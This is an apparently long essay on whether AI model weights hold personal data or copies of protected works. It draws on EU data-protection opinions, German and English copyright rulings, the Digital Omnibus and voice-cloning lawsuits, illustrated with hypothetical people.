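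The argument from tokens seems to prove too much, because no single letter in the newspaper report about Marrack is about her either. David Rosenthal, a lawyer at the Swiss firm VISCHER, makes the same point about a scanned CV in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). The image file holds only numbers for pixels, and nobody can read the CV until a program turns them into a picture, but it is still the applicant's personal data. Nolte and colleagues agree that the format is irrelevant. They also object to the Danish data protection authority's comparison of a model to a statistical report, because nobody can query a report with a person's name and get an answer.

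Nolte and colleagues support this with an experiment. GPT-J-6B completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They edited the weights so that it gave "Macron" instead, and conclude that the weights store personal data and that this data can even be edited. But when they asked about the president in other words, the model still answered "Trump", so the edit had apparently changed one way of retrieving the fact but not others. Yona and colleagues' results also count against the Hamburg view. Suppressing one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B removed most of the model's recall about Obama and almost none about Trump, which is hard to explain if the weights encode only general patterns of language. Both findings concern presidents, though, and are weak evidence about a private person such as a bookkeeper.

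The Hamburg authority's argument about effort is better. Under the court's case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money and labour. The authority points out that extracting training data usually takes an expert attack, and that the attacker needs the training data to check the result. Deliberately defeating a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. The argument may well be right for most of what a model has learned about private people. It fails for celebrities because, as VISCHER notes, anyone can get Donald Trump's date of birth from GPT-4o by asking for it.

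### The European regulators' test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators sit together, took up the question in December 2024 at Ireland's request. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the regulators decline to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and leave the decision to case-by-case assessment. Such a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if both of the following are "insignificant" for any data subject, using reasonable means:

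1. the likelihood that someone could extract, directly from the model, personal data about the people whose data went into training, including by probabilistic methods;
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether they meant to or not.

The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and accounts for leaks and unintended uses of the model. The term "insignificant" comes from the same case law on disproportionate effort that the Hamburg authority relies on.

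Two kinds of model are personal data without any further test. The first is a generative model tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice, such as a speech model tuned on recordings of Joel Penhale. The second is a model designed to supply personal data from its training when someone asks about a particular person. Developers of general chatbots might deny that their models fit this second description, but they do want them to answer questions about presidents and film stars.

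Even if a model was not designed to provide personal data, a user who asks it an ordinary question can get Trump's date of birth, so the likelihood of obtaining a celebrity's personal data through queries is far from insignificant. A developer could block such answers, but the EDPB notes that controls on outputs may not stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting the data. Anyone can have that access if the developer has published the weights.

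Marrack's case is much closer. Suppose again that the right prompt produces her phone number once in 1,700 tries. A short program could send that prompt 5,000 times, and her number would come up about three times on average. If every other number came up only once, the person running the program could pick hers out without the council minutes. If the model also kept repeating the council office's number, they would probably pick the wrong one. The most effective prompt is also likely to be the text just before the number in the minutes, which a stranger would be unlikely to have without also having the number.

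A regulator could reasonably decide this either way, so the burden of proof matters. The EDPB puts it on the developer, who must document how it limited personal data in training and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the documents do not show that the measures worked, the regulator may find a breach for that reason alone. This helps Marrack, who cannot run such tests on a commercial model herself. The regulators also expect more testing of a model that the public can use than of one open only to a company's employees.

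Under the phrase "for any data subject", one president's birthday is enough to bring a whole general model under the GDPR, and the developer must then have a legal ground for keeping it. But this alone does not give Marrack rights over the model, because the rights of access and erasure cover only data about the person who asks. She still needs something in the weights that relates to her. Article 11 also lets a developer refuse if it can show that it cannot tell which data are hers, unless she supplies information that helps to find them. Nolte and colleagues suggest that developers could let people propose their own prompts, and Marrack could offer the sentence from the minutes. They add that any reply would need warnings, because nobody can extract everything a model holds and some of its output will be made up.

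The EDPB thinks a model trained on personal data is very likely to need a thorough assessment of whether it is itself personal data, but leaves the result open. Nolte and colleagues read the opinion more strongly, as implying that most such models must be personal data. The two readings will usually lead to the same conclusion for large general chatbots, because those models can produce information about celebrities. They could lead to different conclusions for a small model trained to sort invoices.

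### The prompt as a key

VISCHER rejects both the view that models never contain personal data and the view that they always do. Rosenthal likens a model to a vault full of personal data and the prompt to its key. For someone who will never use the key, he argues, the vault holds no personal data, though they may still have to keep the vault away from people who would use it. This anticipates *EDPS v SRB*, which the court decided a year later. On this reasoning, the legal position of the sealed model on the encrypted drive is fairly clear. While the company holds the encryption key, it could run the model, and a regulator might think it reasonably likely to do so. After the company destroys the only encryption key, nobody can identify Marrack from the drive, and her claim under the GDPR ends.

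Rosenthal proposes three steps. The first is to identify who writes the prompts and who sees the answers. The second is to ask whether these people are reasonably likely to write prompts that bring out personal data not already in the prompt, and could tell whom the data concern. Both their ability and their interest in doing so count. A firm that uses a model only to summarise its own contracts has no reason to ask it about strangers, so for that firm the model contains no personal data. The third step is to vary the wording and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks among likely tokens. If the answer stays the same, the model probably contains it; otherwise, the answer is probably a guess.

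Rosenthal tried the last step on GPT-4o, asking in German for birthdays. It gave Trump's as 14 June 1946. For Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, it gave 9, 14 and 3 October 1987 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and 11 October when he reworded the question. Rosenthal infers that the model had learned a year and a month but no day. Yet when he asked about "Maximilian" Schrems, it gave 11 October with fairly high probability, so the fuller name may have triggered something the short one did not. To find out what a model holds about them, a person would have to try every version of their name.

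The second step is doubtful for public chatbots. Rosenthal thinks their providers must expect questions about public figures, but not factual questions about everyone else, at least until such questions turn up. Many people already ask chatbots about themselves, as 303 EU residents did for Staufer and Morehouse's audit, and some presumably ask about neighbours or job applicants too.

The last step also sets a higher standard than the regulators do. A phone number that appears once in 1,700 tries is not a stable answer, so Rosenthal would presumably class it as a guess. But a calibrated test like the one Cooper and colleagues propose might show that the model had memorised it, and the EDPB expressly includes probabilistic extraction. His approach gives sensible results for the firm with the contracts, but it would miss some of what a model has retained about private people.

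### Invented facts

A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. The reply also included correct details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, complained on his behalf to the Norwegian regulator, and the case is now with the Irish regulator. noyb wants OpenAI to be fined, to delete the output and to adjust the model so that it stops producing such errors.

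The reply itself is very probably personal data, because it was a statement about an identifiable man. False information can be personal data, since otherwise the right to have inaccurate data corrected would make no sense. VISCHER accepts this, and the EDPB expects that people may extract both accurate and inaccurate personal data from models.

The weights may not contain the murder story. Rosenthal imagines a program that combines random names with random birthdays. Some of its output may be personal data, if readers take it to be about a real person, but the program contains nothing about that person. ChatGPT may have worked in a similar way, by adding a familiar kind of crime story to a name. If so, there is no record of the murder in the weights to correct, and the complaint is about what the model does with the man's name. The correct details probably did come from the weights, since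 the model is unlikely to have got his home town and number of sons right by luck. Dorian, whose accusers really did post that he was a fraud, would have a much better argument that the falsehood is in the weights.

OpenAI could reply that a chatbot only generates plausible text, so a false answer is not inaccurate for its purpose. *Nowak* gives this some support, because the court held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. A candidate's wrong exam answers are an accurate record of what he knew, so he cannot ask to correct them. But people put questions to chatbots to find things out, as the man in Norway did, and a regulator is likely to judge accuracy by that purpose. The Hamburg authority would apply the duty of accuracy to the answers but not to the model. In practice this may lead to much the same remedy as applying it to both, since a filter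 that blocks the accusation corrects what users see.

### Lawful and unlawful training

Regulators and courts have mostly dealt with the training stage, where even the Hamburg authority agrees that the GDPR applies. Developers usually justify training on the ground of "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. The EDPB accepts this ground if the interest is lawful, specific and real, the developer needs the data and has no less intrusive way to pursue the interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. This weighing takes into account what those people could reasonably expect. Marrack has no relationship with the developer, wrote none of the four pages and may not know that her aunt's obituary is online. In the developer's favour, the pages were public, and each contributed very little to the model.

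In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted the same ground for Meta and refused a consumer association's request to stop the company from training on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it does not settle the matter. In August a court in Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's similar application because it saw no urgency.

Most large AI developers answer to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because they have their European headquarters there. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, reports a marked rise between 2021 and 2025 in its work with companies on AI products. Much of this work is voluntary and takes place before launch, when the DPC can still influence the design. In one example, from its statement of 4 December, DPC (2026), several companies had planned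 to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read once a user connected an email or messaging account. The DPC told them this would break the GDPR, and they have committed not to do it.

This protects people who never use the agents. If Marrack emails a client whose agent reads his inbox, she does not know that a company could learn from her message. The DPC has also got several companies to promise not to train on sensitive data such as health records, and it reminds people that they can opt out of training. These measures all concern what goes into a model, so the DPC could act without deciding whether weights are personal data.

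Whether a model contains personal data also matters when its developer trained it unlawfully. The EDPB distinguishes three cases. If the model still holds personal data and the same developer runs it, the effect of the unlawful training on later use depends on the circumstances. If another company runs such a model, regulators consider whether that company properly checked where it came from. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its use, and the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful.

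So a patient whose stolen medical records went into a model could object to the model only while someone might extract information about her from it. On Thomson's and Nissenbaum's views of privacy, how the developer got the records would matter in its own right. Under the GDPR, she would still have a complaint about the training, and regulators can do more than fine the developer for a serious breach. But training on stolen records does not by itself make the weights personal data.

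### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its draft, information would not have been personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. The member states opposed this, and on 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position in the Council of the EU that keeps the present definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), part of the idea survives in a new Article 25a. Under that article, pseudonymised data are not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them, but become personal again if the recipient passes them to someone who can. For coded files, this is close to *EDPS v SRB*. It would probably change little for a chatbot company, whose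 own users can type in a name.

The member states also changed their minds about AI training. In April they opposed an express rule letting developers rely on legitimate interests for it, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The October text contains such a rule, Article 88bis, which covers both developing and operating AI. According to the Cornelißen account, the balancing test remains because it is part of the legal ground the article refers to. In *AI* (2026), a statement on the vote, noyb replies that companies' interests would now almost always prevail, and Schrems calls the result "digital expropriation". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had warned in February that such a clause could create a presumption that reuse is lawful.

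Developers already rely on legitimate interests, and according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection regulators thought the clause unnecessary for that reason. But the clause perhaps still matters, because a developer that can cite an article written for AI will have an easier time in court than one that has to defend every step of the balancing test.

The Council's text gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's proposal did. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the Commission's version as including an unconditional right to object. The Council instead refers to the existing right in Article 21, which requires a person to give reasons based on their particular situation and lets a developer refuse by showing compelling grounds. noyb argues that the reference adds nothing, since Article 21 already applies to processing based on legitimate interests.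 Cornelißen notes that it might extend the right to AI processing on any legal ground. To object, Marrack would have to find out that a model had learned about her and then explain what is special about her situation, and it is unclear what she could say.

The rule on sensitive data comes closest to addressing what stays in a model. Training material is allowed to contain health data and similar information only incidentally, and a developer that finds any must delete it. If that is technically impossible, the developer must keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This fallback limits how the model's representation of a person is used but leaves the representation in place. Most developers would presumably rely on it, since removing one person's details from finished weights is so difficult.

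None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February 2027. Only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. The two members sharing the work in Parliament are far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand accepts no compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

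### Outside the EU

Swiss law has a similar definition of personal data, but the Federal Court explicitly considers motive. In its 2010 *Logistep* judgment, the possibility of identifying someone was not enough, and it also mattered whether anybody had enough interest to make the effort. Under the UK regulator's motivated intruder test, which VISCHER describes, the question is whether a determined person with no prior knowledge and average skills could identify people by legal means. Such a person would ask a chatbot for Marrack's number, and might ask several times in different words, but would probably not write a program to send the same prompt 5,000 times. A model could therefore count as anonymous under this test but not under the EDPB's.

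California has answered this question more directly. A 2024 amendment to its Consumer Privacy Act lists AI systems capable of outputting personal information among the forms in which that information can exist, so a Californian developer could hardly argue that a model contains only relationships between tokens. But the Act excludes information lawfully available to the public, such as government records. If Marrack lived in California, she could not use the Act to remove her phone number from a model that had learned it from council minutes, although she might if the model had learned it from her private messages.

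## Whether a memorised text in the weights is a copy

The court rulings that deal most directly with what a model contains come from copyright cases. Copyright protects works such as novels, songs and photographs, not the people they are about. Hilda Marrack wrote none of the four pages that mention her, so any copyright in the newspaper report belongs to the reporter or the newspaper. If a picture agency owns a photograph of her finishing the charity run, the agency can sue over a copy, but she can't. Many claimants are publishers, agencies or collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters and music publishers, rather than the authors themselves.

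The copyright cases still matter to Marrack because a court must decide what it means for a model to contain something before it can decide whether the model contains a song. Copyright also restricts making copies, not only publishing them. If a memorised passage in the weights counts as a copy, the copyright owner has a claim over the representation itself. Marrack has no such claim under most theories of privacy.

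### Munich and London

EU law gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction of their work "by any means and in any form". GEMA, the German collecting society, relied on this right when it sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had supplied the lyrics largely intact in reply to very simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what they ask a chatbot to produce.

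On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on nearly every point. It compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers, thought the matches too long to be chance, and concluded that training had fixed the lyrics in the model's parameters. The court considered it irrelevant how the storage works, because the law covers copies in any form, including those that people can perceive only with a machine. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs. The court rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. This was the only part of the case about the songwriters themselves rather than their songs.

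A week earlier, the English High Court had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued Stability for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. It dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. But English law also forbids importing an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that the model was one because making it in the UK would have involved copying the photographs. Getty did not argue that the finished model still contained them.

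The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights were the product of patterns learned in training and had never stored any of the photographs. She added, in a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, that a single training image has only a limited effect on the weights.

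The model's file size gives her view some support. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, said in 2022 that 100 terabytes of data, containing two billion images, had been "squished" into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, compared with an average of about 50,000 in the originals. But as with text, the average is a poor guide to how much the model retains of any one image, and researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion.

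The two results could both be right because the courts had different evidence. The Munich judges could compare ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics, while nobody in the London case was trying to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised a particular photograph. A model can memorise one work and not another, just as Llama 3.1 70B memorised *Harry Potter* but retained almost none of the wording of *Sandman Slim*. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The London court's description of weights as the product of patterns learned in training also fits Llama 3.1 70B, which can generate the whole of the first *Harry Potter* book. If that description rules out a copy in Stable Diffusion, it seems to rule one out in Llama too.

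Neither ruling is final. Lemley and Cooper note that the Munich decision is under appeal. Getty has taken its case to the Court of Appeal, with the hearing due in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The disputed songs included "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", according to ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The journalists' union magazine The Freelance reports in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that the court compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings. Both formats discard some of the original, but an MP3 of a song is still generally considered a copy of it.

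The Munich court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States, and again through their memorisation in the model in Germany. The second finding matters to anyone whose material a developer used abroad, because if the weights contain a copy, the owner can object to it wherever the model goes. Getty's import claim failed because the judge found no copy in the model.

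### *Like Company v Google*

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for every member state, and it is now considering its first case on generative AI. The publisher Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, complains that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in Gemini's answers. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the answers.

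On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The Court does not have to follow his advice. According to its press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons were that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that the right in dispute, which EU law gives press publishers, covers online uses of their publications, and training a model is not such a use.

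Szpunar still discusses training at length to help the Court, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He argues that training a language model involves reproducing the works used, and he treats the finished model as a separate matter. If the Court takes his advice, it will not rule on any of this. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had already complained that the Hungarian questions confuse chatbots, language models and search engines, and concern publishers' rights rather than authors' works.

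Szpunar thinks Google may infringe publishers' rights when Gemini fetches articles through web search and reuses them in an answer. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two situations as getting past a paywall and following an article so closely that readers can skip it. Anyone may repeat the facts, so the newspaper that covered Marrack's planning dispute could object to a chatbot that closely followed its report, but not to one that told a stranger in its own words what she had said at the meeting.

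The Court of Justice has yet to rule, and its ruling probably won't settle whether a memorised text in the weights is a copy under EU law. *GEMA v OpenAI* would be an obvious case for deciding that question, if a German court of appeal refers it to the Court.

### Objections to the Munich ruling

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, criticises the Munich court for treating lyrics as copied if someone could reconstruct them from the model's parameters, even if it contains no physical copy of them. The post argues that this stretches the word "reproduction" far beyond its meaning, because it equates statistical relationships with a fixed text.

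The post also objects that the ruling undermines an exception in EU law that lets developers copy works to which they have lawful access for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends and correlations. The court accepted that this exception can cover assembling a training collection, but did not extend it to lyrics that remain in the model. A developer could therefore copy songs legally to train a model, yet the model could be illegal because it accidentally retained a few of them.

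This is a strong practical complaint. Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can eliminate memorisation, and nobody can check for all of it. Cooper's team used more than a year of computing time on graphics processors to test about 0.1% of the books in Books3, itself only a small part of Llama's training data. The complaint seems to me to have only one weakness as a reading of the exception, which is that a model able to recite a lyric has kept more than a pattern or a trend.

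Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that how much text a model retains depends at least partly on choices developers make in training.

Cooper and Grimmelmann count a text as memorised only if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They conclude that a model that has memorised a text is itself a copy in the sense that copyright law uses, and that its outputs are only a symptom of the memorisation. Their paper is an important source for the view that the Munich court took.

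Adi Haviv and colleagues disagree, because they think extraction depends too much on the prompt and on prior knowledge to show that a text is in the weights. According to Lemley and Cooper, they compare it to brain scanning. A scan of someone looking at a picture contains information about the picture, but a recognisable image appears only when a separate program reconstructs one from the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, because the model under study generates the text itself, and that a properly controlled test rules out the prompt as the source. Their reply is convincing for a chapter of a novel, but less so for an email address, because Luo and colleagues found that the prompt often contains most of the answer.

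Someone who accepts that the weights contain a copy could still hold the user responsible. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, argues that individual users, not the companies that provide the models, bear responsibility for outputs. If that were right, Marrack's only complaint about a leaked phone number would be against whoever had asked for it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a video recorder copies any programme equally well, whereas a model is already much better at producing some texts than others before the user types anything.

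### The functional test

American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of what it has memorised. They have mostly rejected a broader claim, that a model is automatically a "derivative work" of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper try to predict what they will do. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

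The American copyright statute defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. This definition is a poor guide because, read literally, it counts a work as fixed only if the author authorised the fixing, so no infringing copy could exist. Courts ignore this requirement, and Lemley and Cooper expect them to look instead at how a model behaves.

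Whether a model contains a copy of a work depends on how much you have to put in to get the work out. To get a novel out of an ordinary computer file, you need only the file's name. Microsoft Word can also produce any novel, but you would have to type the whole novel first, so nobody thinks that Word contains *Hamlet*. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B is close to the file case, since a few opening words are enough to produce it, while *Sandman Slim* is close to the Word case, because thousands of attempts to extract it produce other stories.

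A model reproduces some works only occasionally. Suppose a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as an enormous tree of possible continuations, with the passage on one branch. The other 999 answers were not stored in the model, because a model that stored every answer it could give would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It seems odd to say that the one infringing answer was stored. Lemley and Cooper compare such a model to a set of ingredients that has not yet been made into a meal.

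They acknowledge the weakness in this. The memorised passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other answers has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so it stands out from the other branches. It may even be the most likely continuation. If so, a program that searches for the most probable sequence, instead of picking tokens at random, will often return it on the first attempt. How easy the passage is to extract therefore depends partly on the program used.

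Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a model contains a copy of a work if, and only if, someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They find this unsatisfying as policy. The answer differs for each model and each work, and it can change when researchers find a better way to extract the work, even though the weights stay the same. A copy would also infringe even if nobody prompted the model for it, unless a defence applied. American courts could treat a copy that nobody can practically extract as too trivial to count, or as fair use, but they have not yet done so.

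The remedies could also be drastic. The *New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles. Anyone who downloads published weights would make a new copy of every work they contain, so developers who publish their models would face greater liability than those who keep them private. This difference may be justified because developers can't filter the outputs of weights that others have downloaded, though Lemley and Cooper see no good reason for it.

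They would prefer a law under which liability depended only on whether a model generates infringing output. Authors would then have a claim over use but not over the representation.

### From songs to people

The Munich court's reasoning challenges the Hamburg data protection authority's argument about names. If a lyric can be stored as scattered probabilities, then splitting "Mia Müller" into fragments does not show that a model stores nothing about her. The London judge's description of weights as learned patterns is much closer to Hamburg's view. Neither court applied data protection law, so neither ruling binds a regulator.

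The functional test gives a less clear answer for Marrack's phone number. If the model produces it once in 1,700 attempts, the number looks like one of Lemley and Cooper's ingredients. But there are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so hers may well be the most likely unless a more familiar number ranks higher, and a search for the most probable sequence would then find it quickly. The searcher would probably still need the sentence from the minutes as a prompt, whereas anyone can buy one of Frances Tulloch's novels and test a model with its first line. European regulators, who consider the chance of extraction by any reasonably likely means, might reach a different answer.

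Any test for memorised copies would miss most of what a model has learned about a person. A model may associate Marrack with bookkeeping, a planning dispute and a family illness without having memorised a single sentence about her, so there would be no copy to extract. Even if the newspaper sued successfully and the developer removed its report from the weights, the model could still describe the dispute in other words.

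Copyright deliberately does not cover such knowledge. It protects an author's expression and lets anyone use the facts. That limit is sensible for a newspaper, which should not be able to stop others from reporting what happened at a public meeting. But it was never meant to settle what people may know about Marrack, and she is concerned with the facts. If a chatbot suggested that she might carry the Huntington's gene, she would hardly care whether it used the obituary's words or its own.

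An extraction test also favours people whom the web mentions often, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. A president's date of birth would pass easily, though the public has a good claim to know it. For private people, the test works best on exact details that appear in many places, such as an address that an ex-partner has posted on fifty websites.

The company in the earlier example keeps a model on an encrypted drive and never runs it. If the model had memorised one of Tulloch's novels, she could argue under the Munich ruling that the drive holds an unlawful copy, even though nobody had read that copy. Marrack, whose phone number may be on the same drive, could not make that argument, because a phone number is a fact and she is not its author.

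## Voices, faces and digital replicas

Copyright gives Joel Penhale little protection either. His publishers probably own the rights in most of his audiobooks, and copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds, not the voice that made them, so it doesn't stop anyone from recording an imitation. A speech model that reads out a recipe in Penhale's voice copies no passage from any audiobook, even if listeners think they are hearing him. Any claim he has must come from laws and moral principles about imitating people, many of which are older than AI.

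### How a program clones a voice

A speaker embedding comes from a network called a speaker encoder. Engineers developed these networks for speaker verification, which checks that a caller is who they say they are. In 2018 Ye Jia and colleagues at Google adapted one for speech generation in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*. They trained the encoder on recordings of about 18,000 people to turn a few seconds of speech into 256 numbers.

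Training pulls together the embeddings of recordings by one person and pushes apart those of different people. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In a toy version with two numbers per recording, two clips of Penhale might give (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.96. A stranger's clip at (−0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0 with the first of them. For a recording with embedding x by speaker j, training reduces

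L = −s_j + log(exp s₁ + … + exp sₙ), where s_k = w cos(x, c_k) + b.

Here c_k is the average embedding of speaker k, and w and b are learned numbers. L falls as the recording's embedding moves closer to its own speaker's average and away from everyone else's. Because each person says many different things, the words don't help identify the speaker, so the encoder learns to keep what stays the same across recordings, such as pitch, timbre and accent.

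A second network takes the text and the 256 numbers and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. A third turns the spectrogram into sound. When a user uploads a clip of Penhale, the system computes his embedding without changing any weights, so it can clone his voice even if he was not among the 18,000. Jia and colleagues also gave the second network random embeddings, and it produced voices unlike those of the people it had trained on. Penhale's embedding is therefore one point in a space of possible voices, many of which belong to no real person.

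Some newer systems don't need a separate embedding. Microsoft's VALL-E, from 2023, takes a three-second clip as the beginning of a recording and continues it with new words in the same voice, much as a language model continues a text. The voice is then present only in the clip and, while the model runs, in its activations.

A music or speech model that has learned a voice in training stores it only in *diffuse* form. Typing the singer's name may reproduce the voice if captions in the training data named the singer, and a description of the genre and vocals might produce something close even if they didn't. The company may be unable to tell how much any one singer contributed to a voice in the output. Similarly, an image generator may have learned an actor's face from thousands of captioned photographs without anyone computing a face template.

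### Imitation to sell something

Most of the law in this area is about selling things. The right of publicity, which many US states recognise, lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. The best-known case on voices is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency, which had a licence for the song, then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. A federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product is a tort under California law.

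The court objected to the commercial, not to Hedwig's ability to imitate Midler. It held that California's publicity statute did not apply because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own, but Midler won under the older, judge-made law.

Penhale is much less famous than Midler, so a rule for widely known singers might not protect him. *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) is more promising for him. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, had made recordings for clients they met on a freelancing website. They say the clients described the recordings as being for research or internal use, and that the AI company Lovo then sold clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected the claim that the clones infringed copyright, because they were new sounds that only imitated the recordings. But he allowed claims for breach of contract, under consumer protection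 law, and under New York's civil rights law, which covers the commercial use of anyone's voice, famous or not.

In Tokyo, the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued TikTok over more than 180 videos in which an AI voice much like his narrated urban legends and trivia. As Amber V (2026) reports in *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*, TikTok replied that the voice was a generic male one and that the uploader claimed to have trained the AI on a friend. The account shared the name "Nanami" with one of Tsuda's best-known characters, so a coincidence is hard to believe.

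The Tokyo District Court dismissed Tsuda's case on 30 September 2026 because the account and its videos were already gone. But the judge wrote that the human voice is "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", according to KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. She added that using a voice without permission, with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal, infringes publicity rights. No Japanese court had recognised this before. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) says the court did not decide whether anyone had infringed Tsuda's own rights, so her remarks on voice rights are a statement of principle.

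David Greene, a former host on the US public radio network NPR, is suing Google over NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. Greene says that the male host imitates him. Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor, according to Particle's *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Greene's complaint, Boies Schiller Flexner's *Greene v. Google* (2026), relies on a forensic company's comparison of the two voices. The company scored them 53 to 60 on a scale from −100 to 100, found little or no similarity between the AI host and other NPR hosts, and concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene.

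The score is weak evidence for that conclusion because it measures how alike two voices are, and an actor who happens to sound like Greene would also score well. The other NPR hosts are useful controls, but a better test would compare the AI host with thousands of American men of about Greene's age and accent. Even if only one man in 10,000 scored as high as Greene, that would be more than 10,000 men in the United States.

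Greene may not need to prove anything about training. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that his complaint was about the copying of his broadcasts, which copyright law governs. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) and returned the case to state court. He held that Greene's claims concern what NotebookLM produces, and that a voice, unlike a particular performance, is not fixed in any recording. Google also argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the imitating there, but Breyer replied that the ruling was about imitating voices in general.

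The order helps Greene, but it also limits what others in his position can claim. In a footnote, Breyer says that if Greene were arguing that the copying was itself unlawful or unfair, copyright law would displace that claim. A voice actor who objects under state law to the training rather than the imitation therefore risks losing, and may be unable to sue under copyright law either, because someone else often owns the copyright. A claim about imitation could still lead to the deletion of data. In its notice moving the case, Google (2026) says that Greene also wants it to delete data acquired from him or related to him.

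In October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, as Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. A demurrer argues that a complaint would fail even if everything in it were true, so the judge has not yet ruled on the facts. If Google did hire an actor, the case will probably depend on whether it wanted him to sound like Greene. Greene's claim under the publicity statute would also face the problem Midler had with Hedwig, since the voice would be the actor's own.

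A proposed class action against Suno, the song generator in the second Munich copyright ruling, concerns voices that a model has learned. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes the case, in which Isbell, a singer, and several other musicians accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify them. They say users can type an artist's name and get songs that evoke the artist. Suno answers that the prompt is the user's act, that its software replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, and that its training data has no field for an artist's name.

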